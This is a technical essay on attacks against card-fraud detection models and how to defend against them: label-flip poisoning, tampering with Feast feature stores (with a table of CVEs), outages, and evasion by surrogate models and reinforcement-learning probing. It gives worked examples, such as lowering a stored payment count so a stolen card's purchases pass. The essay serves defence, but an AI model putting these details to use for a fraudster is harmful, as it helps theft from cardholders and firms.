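*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* flipped 5%, 10% and 20% of the labels on images. On handwritten digits, a random forest never lost more than 0.75 percentage points of accuracy, while logistic regression lost about 7 points at the highest rate. A forest averages many trees, so scattered errors tend to cancel out. However, no digit is as rare as fraud, and overall accuracy can hide a serious loss in a class that makes up 0.2% of the data.

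In *A Comparative Analysis of Backdoor and Label-Flipping Attacks*, Fashoto, Olamijuwon and colleagues (2025) compared random label flips, strategic label flips and a backdoor on three tree-based models. They poisoned 5% of the fraudulent and 15% of the legitimate training data, drawn from a widely used public dataset of European card purchases from September 2013. Strategic flipping did the most damage, reducing the area under the precision-recall curve to 0.62 for AdaBoost, a model that combines many weak classifiers. The most robust result was 0.89, for a random forest with a backdoor. These two scores come from different models under different attacks, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much more damaging strategic flipping is than random flipping.

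The design also differs considerably from an attack in which a bank insider hides frauds. In the original data, 5% of the frauds is about 25 payments, while 15% of the legitimate payments is more than 42,000. The researchers balanced the classes with SMOTE, a method that creates artificial frauds by blending real ones. If they flipped the labels first, legitimate payments mislabelled as fraud would have outnumbered the real frauds many times over, and SMOTE would have used them to create artificial frauds. The experiment would then resemble an attack that files a large number of false disputes.

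Research outside finance has long shown that flipping chosen labels does more harm than flipping random ones. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) includes an algorithm for choosing the most damaging labels to flip. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) cites work on spam filters in which relabelling a small share of spam as legitimate considerably weakened detection. It adds that unusual test errors may reveal label flipping. However, a thief who changes 21 labels would cause hardly any such errors.

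For card fraud, one experiment, evidence from other fields and simple arithmetic support ranking targeted label flipping above random flipping. The size of the effect is still unknown at a realistic fraud rate, with only fraud labels changed and a clean test set.

### How a poisoned model hides the evidence

Investigators mostly look at payments that the model has flagged. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* describes a study of 12 million real card payments in which the system raised 100 alerts a day and the investigators' answers became new training labels. The model therefore partly determines which payments get labelled. If false labels have trained it to treat a type of fraud as safe, it stops flagging that type for investigators to check.

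In the example with 21 changed labels, the new model scores the rare combination just below the threshold, so investigators, who used to see some of these payments, now see none. New frauds of this type enter the training set as legitimate unless the cardholder complains. If the true fraud rate is 50%, cardholders would have to report more than 90% of the frauds before the firm retrains to bring the recorded rate back above 45%. The attacker could stop after the first 21 changes, and the error might still last well beyond the 90 days those records stay in the window.

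The margin in that example is narrow. Pushing a combination with a true fraud rate of 80% below the threshold would take 141 false labels, and the model would recover once cardholders reported about 57% of the frauds. These reports therefore limit the attack, because they arrive regardless of the model's score, unless the fraud is too small for anyone to notice.

As with other tampering, testing the model on payments from the same records can fail to reveal the damage. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) notes that a model's performance on noisy labels can substantially overstate its accuracy on clean data.

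### Random checks of approved payments

The direct remedy is to investigate some payments that the model classifies as safe. At the higher threshold, the example processor approves 993,510 payments a day and misses 500 frauds among them, or about one in 2,000. If investigators used 100 of their 1,000 daily reviews to check randomly chosen approved payments, they would find about one fraud every 20 days. Using those 100 reviews to check randomly chosen alarms would confirm about 23 frauds a day. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies* also concludes that choosing every investigation at random is impractical for any real system, and its algorithm sets aside only part of the daily alerts for exploration.

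Such a sample can estimate how much fraud the model misses overall, but it is unlikely to find a narrow attack. The rare combination produces four or five payments a day, and 100 random checks would hit one of them about once in six years. It would be more efficient to score each payment with an older model too, and check those that the older model would decline but the new one approves. This takes extra computing and works only if the older model predates the false labels.

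In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) works out how much random auditing a firm would need before letting a model act alone. The framework divides fraud scores into bands. It automates a band only if past random audits show, with high confidence, that the error rate is below a limit, and it sends everything else to human review. Audits become less informative as they age, so the firm has to state in advance how fast it thinks the error rate could change. Deng proves that some such assumption is unavoidable, because until the current labels arrive, the same observations could occur whether every automatically approved payment is legitimate or every one is fraudulent.

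Deng simulated the audits on three datasets, one each of online payments, card payments and Bitcoin transactions. Assuming no change over time, the framework automated 84.4% of the IEEE-CIS online payments and 67.4% of the card payments from the 2013 dataset. The human workload, including audits, was 24.1% and 46.0% of all payments, respectively. Even at the lower rate, the example processor would have to review 241,000 payments a day, but its investigators can manage only 1,000. Fewer audits delay when the firm can trust the model, while too many add more work than they save. The simulation also assumes that an audit reveals the true label, which a bribed auditor would not report.

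### Controls on people and tools

A single bribed investigator can falsify only a limited number of labels. If 20 investigators share the 1,000 daily reviews and 23% of the alarms are real frauds, each sees about 12 frauds a day. An investigator who marked them all as legitimate would produce about 1,035 false labels in 90 days, so reaching 9,000 in that time would take almost nine corrupt investigators. But one investigator could produce 21 false labels in two days, if the right cases came up.

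Having two people decide every case would halve the number of cases the team can handle. Reviewing a random 10% of cases a second time would add only 100 reviews a day and have an 89% chance of catching at least one of 21 false verdicts. One wrong verdict does not prove intent, since a careless investigator could make the same mistake. The firm should also assign cases at random, so that nobody can steer an accomplice's payments to a particular investigator, and should reach cardholders through contact details that were on file before the suspicious payment.

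An audit log should record the old label, the new one, the account that made the change and the evidence for it. A thief needs labels changed from fraud to legitimate, and these changes should be rarer than the daily corrections that follow customers' complaints. It therefore makes sense to require a second person's approval only for changes from fraud to legitimate, although this will delay clearing honest customers whose payments were wrongly recorded as fraud.

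Logs and approvals depend on the software that enforces them. Label Studio is a popular tool for annotating many kinds of training data, and security databases published two serious flaws in it in 2026. According to OSV's August advisory, *CVE-2026-76073* (2026), versions up to 1.23.0 let any logged-in user read, change or delete other organisations' annotations on the same installation. The software checked that the user had logged in but not which organisation the annotation belonged to. The advisory rates the severity at 8.7 out of 10.

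The other flaw affects versions up to 1.22.0. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22033* (January 2026) and the record of the same name from CERT.hr, Croatia's computer emergency team, explain that a user could plant a script that runs in colleagues' browsers and takes over their accounts. This would weaken the controls above, because a log would attribute the intruder's changes to the colleague, and an intruder with two accounts could approve their own changes. The advisories show weak points in a labelling tool, but they aren't evidence that anyone has used them to falsify fraud labels, and many fraud teams record verdicts in a case-management system instead. Whichever tool it uses, a firm can keep it off shared installations, install updates promptly and compare exported labels with the original chargebacks and call records. The comparison takes staff time, but it doesn't depend on the tool being secure.

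### Waiting, relabelling and tolerant training

Waiting for labels to mature gives customers time to report missed frauds and can also help with false disputes, but it slows the model's learning. Visa's Compelling Evidence 3.0 programme lets a merchant contest a dispute with details such as the customer's device and email address. The firm should then reconsider the label separately from the refund. Eleven institutions told Mattei and van Wezel that they write off 36% of these contested cases and repay the customer, sometimes to keep the relationship. A system that labels every refunded payment as fraud would therefore include refunds given as goodwill. Waiting does not help against a bribed investigator or an intruder, because their labels look final from the start.

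Paudice and colleagues' defence looks for suspicious labels and changes them. This is risky when fraud is rare, because a payment's closest neighbours in the data will usually be legitimate. A method that relabels payments to match their neighbours would therefore mark many real frauds as legitimate, especially those that best imitate honest customers.

Noise-tolerant training does not change the labels but reduces the influence of those the model rates as unlikely. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* describes how wrongly labelled examples and correctly labelled but hard ones look much alike during training. In fraud detection, the hard examples include the first cases of a new scheme, and a model that gives them less weight will be slower to detect it. Many noise-tolerant methods also assume that label errors are random or depend only on the class. *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial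 Graph* finds that existing methods cannot fully handle hidden fraud, where the errors cluster. An attacker who targets 21 labels in one region of the data creates such a cluster deliberately.

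## Unauthorised access to the feature store

A fraud model works from features that other programs have calculated, so it can misjudge a payment even when every payment record and label is correct. Someone who can change those features controls part of the model's input. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) includes the feature store among the assets a firm has to protect. The main advantage of a feature store is that experiments, retraining and live scoring all take their features from one source, which several models can share. For the same reason, an intruder who breaks into it may be able to affect all of these uses.

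### From past payments to a live lookup

Feast is an open-source feature store. In *Machine learning data stack for real-time fraud detection using Feast on GCP*, Parthasarthy and Damji (2021) use it to build a small payment-fraud system and name Gojek and Postmates among the companies that had adopted it.

In one fraud-detection system that uses the feature store Feast, a scheduled query on a data warehouse counts the payments each customer made in the last seven days. The dated results go into the offline store. To build a training set, Feast matches each past payment with the customer's count at that time. Another job copies the newest counts into the online store, a step called materialisation. According to Feast's *Overview*, the online store keeps only the latest value of each feature for each customer or card. When a payment arrives, the scoring service looks up the customer's count,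 adds details from the request such as the location, and passes everything to the model.

A daily query would miss a thief who makes 14 payments in an hour, so a stream processor updates fast-changing features as payments arrive. Aghabozorgi and Lin use both methods in their design, and they list many payments in a short time among the signs of a stolen card.

The registry records each feature's name, the source of its data and sometimes the function that calculates it. In Feast it also holds the access permissions, as Feast's *Permission* explains, so someone who can change the registry may be able to give themselves access to everything else. Protecting the registry isn't enough, because an intruder could edit the scheduled query in the warehouse that produces the seven-day count.

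A sensible division of access would look like this:

| Part | What it holds | Who needs to read it | Who needs to write to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry and query code | Feature definitions and permissions | Engineers and the jobs that calculate features | The release process, after a review |
| Offline store | Dated feature values for past payments | The training job and analysts | The batch job |
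| Online store | The latest values for each card | The scoring service | The loading job and the stream processor |

### What each kind of access allows

An intruder who can read the registry learns which features the model may use, and the offline store shows their values for millions of past payments. An intruder who also has the labels could train a surrogate model and estimate which features matter most. The online store is more useful for choosing victims, because a card's stored 30-day average would show a thief how large a purchase could be without looking unusual. The intrusion exposes customers' spending habits even if the intruder never makes a payment. The scoring service reads a card's features only when somebody uses the card, so the firm can look for reads that have no matching payment.

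Tampering with the offline store, like tampering with other stored records, corrupts the next training set. In Feast it can also affect live scores, because materialisation copies the newest offline values into the online store. If an intruder lowers a customer's seven-day count in the offline store before that job runs, the false count ends up in both stores.

If an intruder changes a card's feature values in the online store, the change takes effect at the next payment on that card. It does not affect the training data unless the firm records the values it served and later trains on them. Recording them is useful because they are exactly what the model saw, but the false values an intruder used to disguise a fraud would then enter the training set. Recalculating the features from the payment records keeps those values out.

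Changing a feature's definition can affect every card. Suppose an intruder rewrites "payments in the last hour" so that it no longer counts purchases at an accomplice's shop. A thief can then use a stolen card there repeatedly while the count stays at zero, and the feature still looks normal for customers who shop elsewhere. Live scores change once the stream processor loads the new definition. When the firm recalculates its past features, the offline values change too, and the next model learns from counts that omit the shop's purchases.

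### One altered count

The following scoring rule is invented and much simpler than a real model. A payment's fraud score is 0.02, plus 0.05 for each earlier payment on the card in the last hour, plus 0.15 if the card has never been used at the merchant. The threshold is 0.60.

A thief has made 14 payments in the last hour and now tries a new merchant. The score is 0.02 + 14 × 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.87, so the firm declines the payment. If an intruder changes the online value from 14 to 1, the score becomes 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.22 and the firm approves the payment. Changing the value to 8 would be less conspicuous, and the firm would still approve the payment, with a score of 0.57.

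How much the thief gains depends on how the stream processor updates the count. If it recounts the card's payments each time, the next lookup returns 15 and only one payment gets through. If it simply adds one to the stored number, the false count rises from 1 to 2 to 3, and the rule approves eight payments at new merchants before the count reaches 9. (This ignores earlier payments that drop out of the hour.)

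The model file hasn't changed, so its checksum still matches and checking it doesn't reveal the error. Rerunning the model on the recorded input doesn't help either, because the model receives the same false count of 1 and again returns 0.22, the correct score for that input. The online store keeps only the latest value, and the stream processor may already have replaced the false one. To find the error, the firm needs a log of the values it served and has to compare them with a new count from the payment records.

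### Comparing online values with the payment records

Firms have reason to make this comparison even when there is no attacker. A model trained on one version of a feature and served another can fail badly, a problem that Feast's *What Is a Feature Store?* calls training-serving skew. The basic check is to take a payment's served features from the log, recalculate them from the payments recorded up to that moment, and investigate large differences.

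Small differences between the served count and the true count are normal. If the stream processor runs a few seconds behind, it may serve 13 when the true count is 14. Such delays make the count too low, as a thief would want, and they matter most during a rapid burst of payments. A delay of a few seconds is unlikely to explain a served count of 1 when the true count is 14, but it might explain a count of 8 if the burst was fast enough.

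If the example processor recalculates the features of a random 1% of its payments, or 10,000 a day, it has an 87% chance of checking at least one of 200 altered payments. For a single card with eight altered payments, the chance is only 8%. Recalculating all 1 million overnight would include every altered payment, but only after the thief has the goods. The firm could also recalculate the features of every payment that a customer reports as fraud, which is about 2,000 a day at most. This focuses the checks on payments that an intruder may have helped to get approved.

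The firm can also check features against each other before it approves a payment. If the online store lists $1,120 as the card's total for the last hour and $95 as its largest payment, a payment count of 1 is impossible. To pass the check, the intruder would have to change all three values consistently. The check takes almost no computing, but it works only for features with a fixed arithmetical relation.

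Comparing the online store with the offline store detects less tampering than recalculating the feature values from the payment records. The two stores agree if a false value started in the offline store and materialisation copied it to the online store. They also agree if somebody changes a feature definition that both use. The firm therefore needs to keep an approved copy of each definition where the feature store's administrators can't edit it, and to recalculate the values with that copy.

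### Missing and late features

An attacker may also stop features from arriving. Redis, the company behind a database often used for online feature stores, points out that the time limit for authorising a payment stays the same even if the fraud score is late. The payment is then either declined or approved without a fraud check. A thief would prefer approval, while someone who wants to disrupt the firm would be content with a declined payment.

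At the example processor, a ten-minute outage affects about 6,940 payments, of which about 14 are fraudulent. Declining them all would turn away more than 6,900 honest customers, compared with 4,990 false positives in a whole normal day at the higher threshold. Approving them all would let through about ten more frauds than usual. Approval looks like the better choice if the outage is accidental, but it is a bad one if a thief caused the outage and has 500 stolen cards ready.

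A more careful fallback would approve small payments and score the rest with a simpler model that uses only the fields in the request. Nguyen and colleagues' random forest was less accurate without aggregated features, but it still worked. For doubtful online purchases, the firm could ask the customer for a one-time code, one of the checks Aghabozorgi and Lin describe. The firm should also limit how much one card can spend during the outage.

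The default for a single missing value needs similar care. Under the invented rule, replacing a missing hourly count with zero gives a payment at a new merchant a score of 0.17, so deleting the count works even better for the thief than changing it to 1. An average value would have a similar effect, because most cards are used for few payments in an hour. A default of 9 would stop every such payment, including those on new cards with no history. The firm can distinguish new cards from cards with deleted counts by checking the card's age, because a three-year-old card in regular use should have a history.

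Late features are harder to notice than missing ones because they look like ordinary values. If updates stop for an hour, a card with 14 recent payments may still show a count of zero. Google Cloud's *Serve features from online store* describes a service that returns the most recent non-blank value when a card has several records. This is convenient for a customer's home country but risky for an hourly count, because a failed update may leave the scoring service with an old number and no sign that anything is missing.

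The documentation for Feast 0.11, an old release, lists separate status codes for values that are not found in the store, blank or older than the allowed age. These codes help only if the scoring service acts on them. The allowed age also has to suit the feature, because a 30-day average can be a day old without much harm but an hourly count can't.

A freshness alarm that tracks the share of old values across all cards would catch a general delay but miss an intruder who holds back updates for one card. To detect this, the firm can compare the time of the card's last payment with the time of its last feature update. If the card was used two minutes ago but its count was last updated 40 minutes ago, the scoring service should not rely on the count.

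### Known flaws in Feast

Feast introduced role-based permissions in November 2024, as Martinoli and Arceo (2024), in *Feast Launches Role Based Access Control (RBAC)!*, announced. They take effect only if the firm configures them. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-18941* (2026) treats the open default as a vulnerability in its own right, because anyone who can reach the feature, offline or registry server over the network can use it without logging in. (Red Hat includes Feast in OpenShift AI, its platform for running machine-learning systems, and a CVE number identifies a publicly recorded flaw.)

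Even with authentication turned on, a missing permission check let any logged-in user reload all features into the online store, as Red Hat's *CVE-2026-18947* (2026) describes. This could corrupt data and overload the service, so it is a practical example of the denial attack above. The most serious flaws concern the functions in the registry. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-18948* (2026) describes how a malicious function could run the attacker's code on the servers. OSV's *CVE-2026-56121* (2026) covers a similar flaw, in which the registry server opened a submitted function before checking whether the sender had permission. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-56121*, this attack worked only where somebody had explicitly started a registry server, which OpenShift AI doesn't do by default.

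Earlier records concern access to files. Red Hat's *Bug 2429302 (CVE-2026-23536)* (2026) reports that outsiders could read files on the feature server, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-23537* reports that they could also write them. Red Hat offers no workaround for the write flaw, but Snyk's *Missing Authorization Affecting feast package* (2026) names a fixed version. GitLab's *CVE-2025-11157* (2026) covers a job that loads the online store on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-11157* gives the mitigation.

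| Record | Part of the system | What the flaw allows | Affected versions | Fix or mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-11157 | Loading job on Kubernetes | Running code, for someone who can edit the job's settings | Feast 0.53.0 | Restrict who can edit the settings files |
| CVE-2026-23536 | Feature server | Reading files without a login | Feast up to 0.58.0 | Move to a later version |
| CVE-2026-23537 | Feature server | Writing files without a login | Feast before 0.60.0 | Feast 0.60.0 |
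| CVE-2026-56121 | Registry server | Running code without permission | Feast before 0.63.0 | Feast 0.63.0 |
| CVE-2026-18941 | Default settings | Using the servers without a login | Feast's default configuration; OpenShift AI 2.25, 3.3 and 3.4 | Updated OpenShift AI builds; turn on authentication |
| CVE-2026-18947 | Loading of the online store | Reloading all features without permission | OpenShift AI 2.25 and 3.3 | Updated builds; restrict network access |
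| CVE-2026-18948 | Functions in the registry | Running code on the servers | OpenShift AI 2.25, 3.3 and 3.4 | Updated builds; turn on authentication and block registry writes by default |

None of these records describes an attack on a bank or payment processor, or a fraud committed by altering features. CISA listed no exploitation of the three August flaws, but it made those entries on 11 August 2026, one day after Red Hat published the flaws. An intruder could have used the flaws to get into an affected and reachable installation, but it is unknown whether anyone has done so to get stolen cards approved.

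The databases that Feast uses need their own passwords, and they need separate updates because updating Feast does not fix flaws in them. The documentation for Kubeflow, another open-source machine-learning project, lists BigQuery, Snowflake and Redshift as options for the offline store, and Redis, Datastore and DynamoDB for the online store.

### Roles, reviews and signatures

Feast can grant permission to read or write each store separately, so the scoring service can have read access to the online store and nothing else. Snowflake separates producers, who create features, from consumers, who read them. Even after a firm turns on permissions in Feast, any feature without one is open to every user. A Feast command lists these features, and it makes sense to run it after every release.

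These permissions apply only to requests that go through Feast's servers, so an intruder who logs in to the online database directly bypasses them. Databricks' *Access control (legacy)* describes a similar gap in an older product, where the feature store's permissions don't govern the table that holds the data. The firm therefore has to set the same limits in each database and accept connections only from the machines that need them.

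OWASP's *Development-time threats* recommends monitoring for suspicious changes to data, such as those made outside office hours. Checking the time of a change suits a warehouse table that engineers edit by hand, but programs write to the online store day and night. A better alarm there would go off whenever an account other than the loading job's or the stream processor's writes to the store. It would still miss an intruder who has taken over one of those two programs, which is a reason to keep recalculating features from the payments.

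To protect feature definitions, the firm can have a second engineer review every change and digitally sign the approved version. The jobs that calculate features, including the scheduled queries in the warehouse, should run only definitions with a valid signature. If each job also records which version it used, the firm can tell which payments it scored with a bad definition and recalculate their features before the next retraining.

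## Evasion of a deployed fraud model

An intruder in the feature store can hide a fraud by changing the numbers the model reads. A thief who has only a stolen card must instead find a payment for which the system itself computes harmless-looking numbers. This is evasion: the model, labels and stored features are all intact, but the fraudulent payment still gets a score below the threshold. (If nobody reports the fraud before the next retraining, the payment may also be the first step of poisoning.)

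### The thief's optimisation problem

The thief wants the most valuable payment that will get through. In symbols, the task is to

maximise *v*(*r*), subject to *s*(φ(*r*, *h*)) ≤ τ and *r* ∈ *R*.

Here *r* is the payment request, with its amount, time, merchant and device, *v*(*r*) is what the thief gains from it, and *h* is the card's history. The function φ turns *r* and *h* into features, *s* turns the features into a fraud score, and τ is the threshold. *R* is the set of payments the thief can make, which excludes, for instance, any purchase above the card's limit.

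Suppose a model adds 0.002 to a payment's score for every dollar above the card's average, and 0.15 if the card is new to the merchant. The average is $30, and the firm declines payments that score above 0.60. A $300 purchase at a new merchant scores 270 × 0.002 + 0.15 = 0.69 and is declined. A thief could avoid this by lowering the amount to $255, which scores exactly 0.60. At a shop where the cardholder has bought before, even $330 would pass, but the thief would need to know the card's history to choose such a shop.

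Research on images uses a different constraint. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, gives the usual definition, in which the attacker changes an input by no more than a small distance ε and the model gets it wrong. The limit on distance keeps an altered photograph looking like the original.

Researchers disagree on whether a fraudster needs such a limit. Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, assume that staff may inspect the altered record, so their method penalises changes to the fields that staff are likely to check. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, argue that investigators see only the few most suspicious payments, so the fraudster only has to pass the automatic check. The second view suits card payments better, since the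 example processor's investigators see only 0.1% of the traffic. The cardholder is the person most likely to notice the fraud, and a distance between feature values does not measure what they will notice.

### Feature values and real payments

Many attack algorithms search directly for feature values that the model would accept. Carminati, Santini and colleagues, in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020), explain that this fails in banking because customers submit payments rather than feature values, and there may be no payment that produces the values the algorithm finds.

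The card in the earlier example had 45 payments totalling $1,350. An algorithm might find that the model would accept a $300 payment if it brought the card's average to $100 over 46 payments. A real $300 payment would bring the average to only $1,650 / 46 = $35.87. To raise it to $100, the thief would have to make a $3,250 payment instead.

Carminati and colleagues therefore simulated an attacker who started with a draft transfer, computed its features from the victim's past transfers, and tested the result. The attacker needed about a month of the victim's transfer history, which malware on the victim's device could supply.

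The FRAUD-RLA paper, by Lunghi and colleagues, divides a payment's features into those the attacker can control (such as the amount), those the attacker knows but cannot change, and those the attacker does not know. It assumes that the last group includes the card's spending history. This group can also include the terminal's history, which an attacker could control only by controlling the terminal too.

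### Imitating the cardholder

An attacker who wants to imitate honest customers needs examples of honest payments but doesn't need fraud labels. Almost any sample of card payments will do, because so few are fraudulent. In *Security evaluation of a banking fraud analysis system*, Carminati, Polino and colleagues (2018) built a tool that disguised frauds this way and confirmed on data from a large Italian bank that such attacks were feasible.

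As a baseline for FRAUD-RLA, Lunghi and colleagues tested a cruder attack that imitates customers in general. The attacker fitted a statistical distribution to either 1,000 payments or the whole training set, then drew new payments from it. On simulated card payments, the best version used the whole training set and got 86% of attempts past a random forest when the attacker could set every feature. The best rate fell to 26% in the more realistic case where the attacker could not set any feature based on the card's or terminal's history. The forest missed 18% of frauds in an ordinary test, so imitation added little in that case.

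Real fraudsters may make little effort to imitate cardholders. Lunghi and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that the cardholder's habits have no apparent influence on most fraudsters before their first fraud on a stolen card.

### Surrogate models and transfer

An attacker with a suitable dataset can train a surrogate model and test payments on it at no risk. The attack then works only if it transfers, meaning that a payment that fools the surrogate also fools the bank's model. Attacks often transfer because models trained on similar data learn similar boundaries between fraud and honest behaviour.

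Carminati and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer between models, using data on bank transfers from 2012 to 2015. The legitimate transfers were real, and they added artificial frauds that made up about 1% of the data. In the black-box case, the attacker trained a random forest on the older of two datasets from the same bank. The bank's six detectors were trained on the newer one, and each flagged the 1% of transactions with the highest scores. The table compares the results of two attack plans with the share of ordinary artificial frauds that each detector missed in validation.

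| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | €2,500 transfers that passed | Victims for whom the bank noticed | €15,000 transfers that passed | Victims for whom the bank noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 4% | 63% | 93% | 62% | 68% |
| XGBoost | 6% | 80% | 69% | 87% | 26% |
| Random forest with an unsupervised model | 10% | 54% | 100% | 84% | 36% |
| Neural network | 13% | 85% | 44% | 88% | 22% |
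| Logistic regression | 54% | 100% | 0% | 98% | 5% |
| Banksealer, a system in use at the bank | 89% | 95% | 6% | 75% | 26% |

The random forest's miss rate rose from 4% to more than 60%, which is good evidence that the attack worked. Banksealer's 95% miss rate under attack is much weaker evidence, because Banksealer already missed 89% of ordinary frauds. Carminati and colleagues had kept the settings of the bank's analysts, who mainly distrusted transactions from abroad.

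An attack can fail even when most of its transfers pass the fraud model. The first plan called for 20 transfers per victim. Of those sent, 63% passed the random forest, but the bank noticed the attack on 93% of victims. If the bank froze an account at the first alarm and each transfer had an independent 63% chance of passing, the thief would get fewer than two transfers through per victim on average.

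The abstract gives evasion rates of 60% to 100%, but some of the paper's results are lower, including the 54% in the table and 52% for a grey-box attack on the random forest. As in the poisoning experiments, the bank never detected white-box attackers.

Cartella and colleagues had one result that is rare in this field, a test on a system in production. They first worked with 1,000 German loan applications, treating the 300 rejected ones as fraud, and attacked an XGBoost model with three algorithms from image research. One of them minimises

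‖*t̃* − *t*‖² + *c* × max(*s*(*t̃*) − τ, 0)

where *t* is the original application, *t̃* is the altered one and *c* is a positive weight. The first term keeps the two close together, and the second penalises any score above the threshold. (This is the formula in its simplest form.)

The original attack software stopped altering an application once its score fell below 0.5, but the model rejected anything above 0.192, so no attack succeeded. When the software used the correct threshold, every attack succeeded. However, many of the altered applications were impossible, and for one algorithm 87% of the values were unrealistic. The researchers then forced every value into a valid form and locked the fields an applicant could not change, and the success rate stayed at 100%.

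The production system was much harder to evade. Cartella and colleagues used a surrogate model to alter 44 fraudulent transactions, then submitted them to the system. The changes lowered the system's score for 35 of them, but it automatically accepted only six of the 44 (13.6%). With so few attempts, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be between about 5% and 27%. They did not disclose what kind of transactions these were, so the result may not apply to card payments.

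*Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a far higher transfer rate on real card payments. The researchers used the public dataset of European purchases from 2013 and gave the attacker full access to a logistic regression model. The attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every feature by the same amount, each in the direction that makes the model more likely to err. The logistic regression model's recall fell from 92% to 56%. The researchers then gave 36 altered frauds to a random forest, which misclassified 34 of them, or 94%.

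This rate is weak evidence of how often a thief would succeed. Nearly all the features in this dataset are anonymised combinations of the original ones, and no customer can set them. In the published example, one such feature moves from −0.002 to −2.2, while the amount changes only from $19.73 to $17.53. Both models were trained on the same data, which makes attacks transfer more easily between them. The forest's ordinary performance is also unclear, because one table gives its recall as 95% and another shows it catching all 96 frauds.

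In the first result, recall stopped falling at 56%, however far the researchers moved the features. Logistic regression adds up weighted features, so a large enough change in the right direction should make the model miss every fraud. The code may have limited the changes or applied them to only some of the frauds, so the attack may be able to lower recall further.

### Repeated probing

An attacker without a surrogate model can experiment on the live system. Methods such as Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump need only the model's decision, which a thief can see at a checkout. Boundary Attack starts from an input that the model accepts and gradually moves it towards the one the attacker wants, checking the decision at each step.

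An attacker can test a card fraud model only by making real payments, and risks losing the card each time. Cards also have different histories, so a result from one card may not hold for another. An attacker targeting an image classifier can instead test altered images in private and submit only the final version.

In the FraudBench benchmark, Zeng and colleagues ran HopSkipJump against XGBoost on the 2013 card data. The area under the precision-recall curve fell to 0.002, compared with 0.774 under Square Attack, which also needs no gradient. The two results are not fully comparable, because HopSkipJump searches for the nearest input on the other side of the threshold, however far away that is. Each run also tested only about ten frauds, because the researchers used a tenth of the dataset and tested on a fifth of that.

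### Learning from approvals and declines

Reinforcement learning is a more efficient way to probe a fraud model. A program chooses an action, receives a reward and gradually favours the actions that bring higher rewards. According to Lunghi and colleagues, El-Awady (2021) showed that this framework suits a criminal who wants to earn as much as possible from a set of stolen cards. The criminal has to balance trying new kinds of payment (exploration) against repeating those that have worked (exploitation).

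FRAUD-RLA applies this idea without a surrogate or a sample of past payments. In each round, the program receives the known features it cannot change, then draws values for those it controls from a probability distribution. The reward is 1 if the system approves the payment and 0 otherwise. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation then adjusts the distribution. The program also learns how the controllable features vary together, since a plausible amount may depend on the type of shop.

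Lunghi and colleagues tested the attack on simulated card payments, the 2013 card data and artificial points. The target combined a random forest or a neural network with a rule that rejected extreme values. The table shows the share of attempts that passed on the simulated payments, averaged over all attempts so far.

| History features the attacker cannot see or set | Forest: first 300 | Forest: first 4,000 | Forest: best imitation | Network: first 300 | Network: first 4,000 | Network: best imitation |
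|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 75% | 86% | 72% | 89% | 90% |
| The terminal's | 12% | 53% | 57% | 64% | 91% | 60% |
| The card's | 32% | 74% | 66% | 79% | 92% | 75% |
| Both | 24% | 28% | 26% | 80% | 97% | 33% |

The last row is most like an ordinary card thief's position. Against the forest, the program did barely better after 4,000 attempts than it did by imitation. The neural network used the same history features and had almost the same recall in ordinary tests (81% versus 82%), yet it approved nearly everything. The program must have found values that the network accepted almost regardless of the card's history. A bank that compared the two models only on past frauds would have little reason to prefer the forest.

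The number of cards lost differs just as much. If the attacker loses one card with every declined payment, the first 300 attempts against the network use up about 60 cards, and all 4,000 use up about 120. Against the forest, the attacker would lose about 228 and 2,880.

On the 2013 data, with half the features unknown to the attacker and another quarter fixed, 64% of 4,000 attempts got past the forest and 96% got past the network. But the features were anonymised and the researchers chose at random which ones the attacker could set, so the attempts do not correspond to anything a customer could do.

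Lunghi and colleagues balanced the data so that half the payments were fraudulent. On the simulated payments, the forest's precision of 95% therefore implies that it flagged about 4.3% of honest payments. That rate would produce about 43,000 false alarms a day at the example processor, so a real firm would need a higher threshold, which would let more frauds pass. The rule against extreme values was far stricter than a real firm could use. It rejected any payment with a feature among the 10% most extreme values, which would exclude about 96% of honest payments if there were 30 independent features.

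### How FraudBench changes the score

The same model can look fragile or robust depending on which altered payments a researcher counts. FraudBench shows this by running the same attack under several protocols. The first lets the attack change any feature in any way within a fixed distance of the original record. The second runs the same attack, then discards impossible records, such as a card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard. The third repairs the record after every step, so the attack searches only valid records. A stricter version also locks the fields an attacker could not change.

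The table gives averages over three runs against a neural network that the attacker had full access to. The first three columns of numbers are areas under the precision-recall curve. The last three are counts of valid records for which the attack changed the model's decision.

| Data | No attack | Any change allowed | Valid records, locked fields | Valid: discarding afterwards | Valid: repairing at each step | Valid: repairing and locking |
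|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS online payments | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.412 | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Simulated card payments (Sparkov) | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.501 | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| Lending Club loans | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |

Zeng and colleagues emphasise the increase from 3.7 to 2,832.3, and rightly conclude that a test that merely discards invalid records can hide a serious weakness. But those records are loans. Borrowers report some of the influential information themselves, and a borrower who asks for less money may really be safer, whereas a payment with a stolen card is fraudulent whatever the amount.

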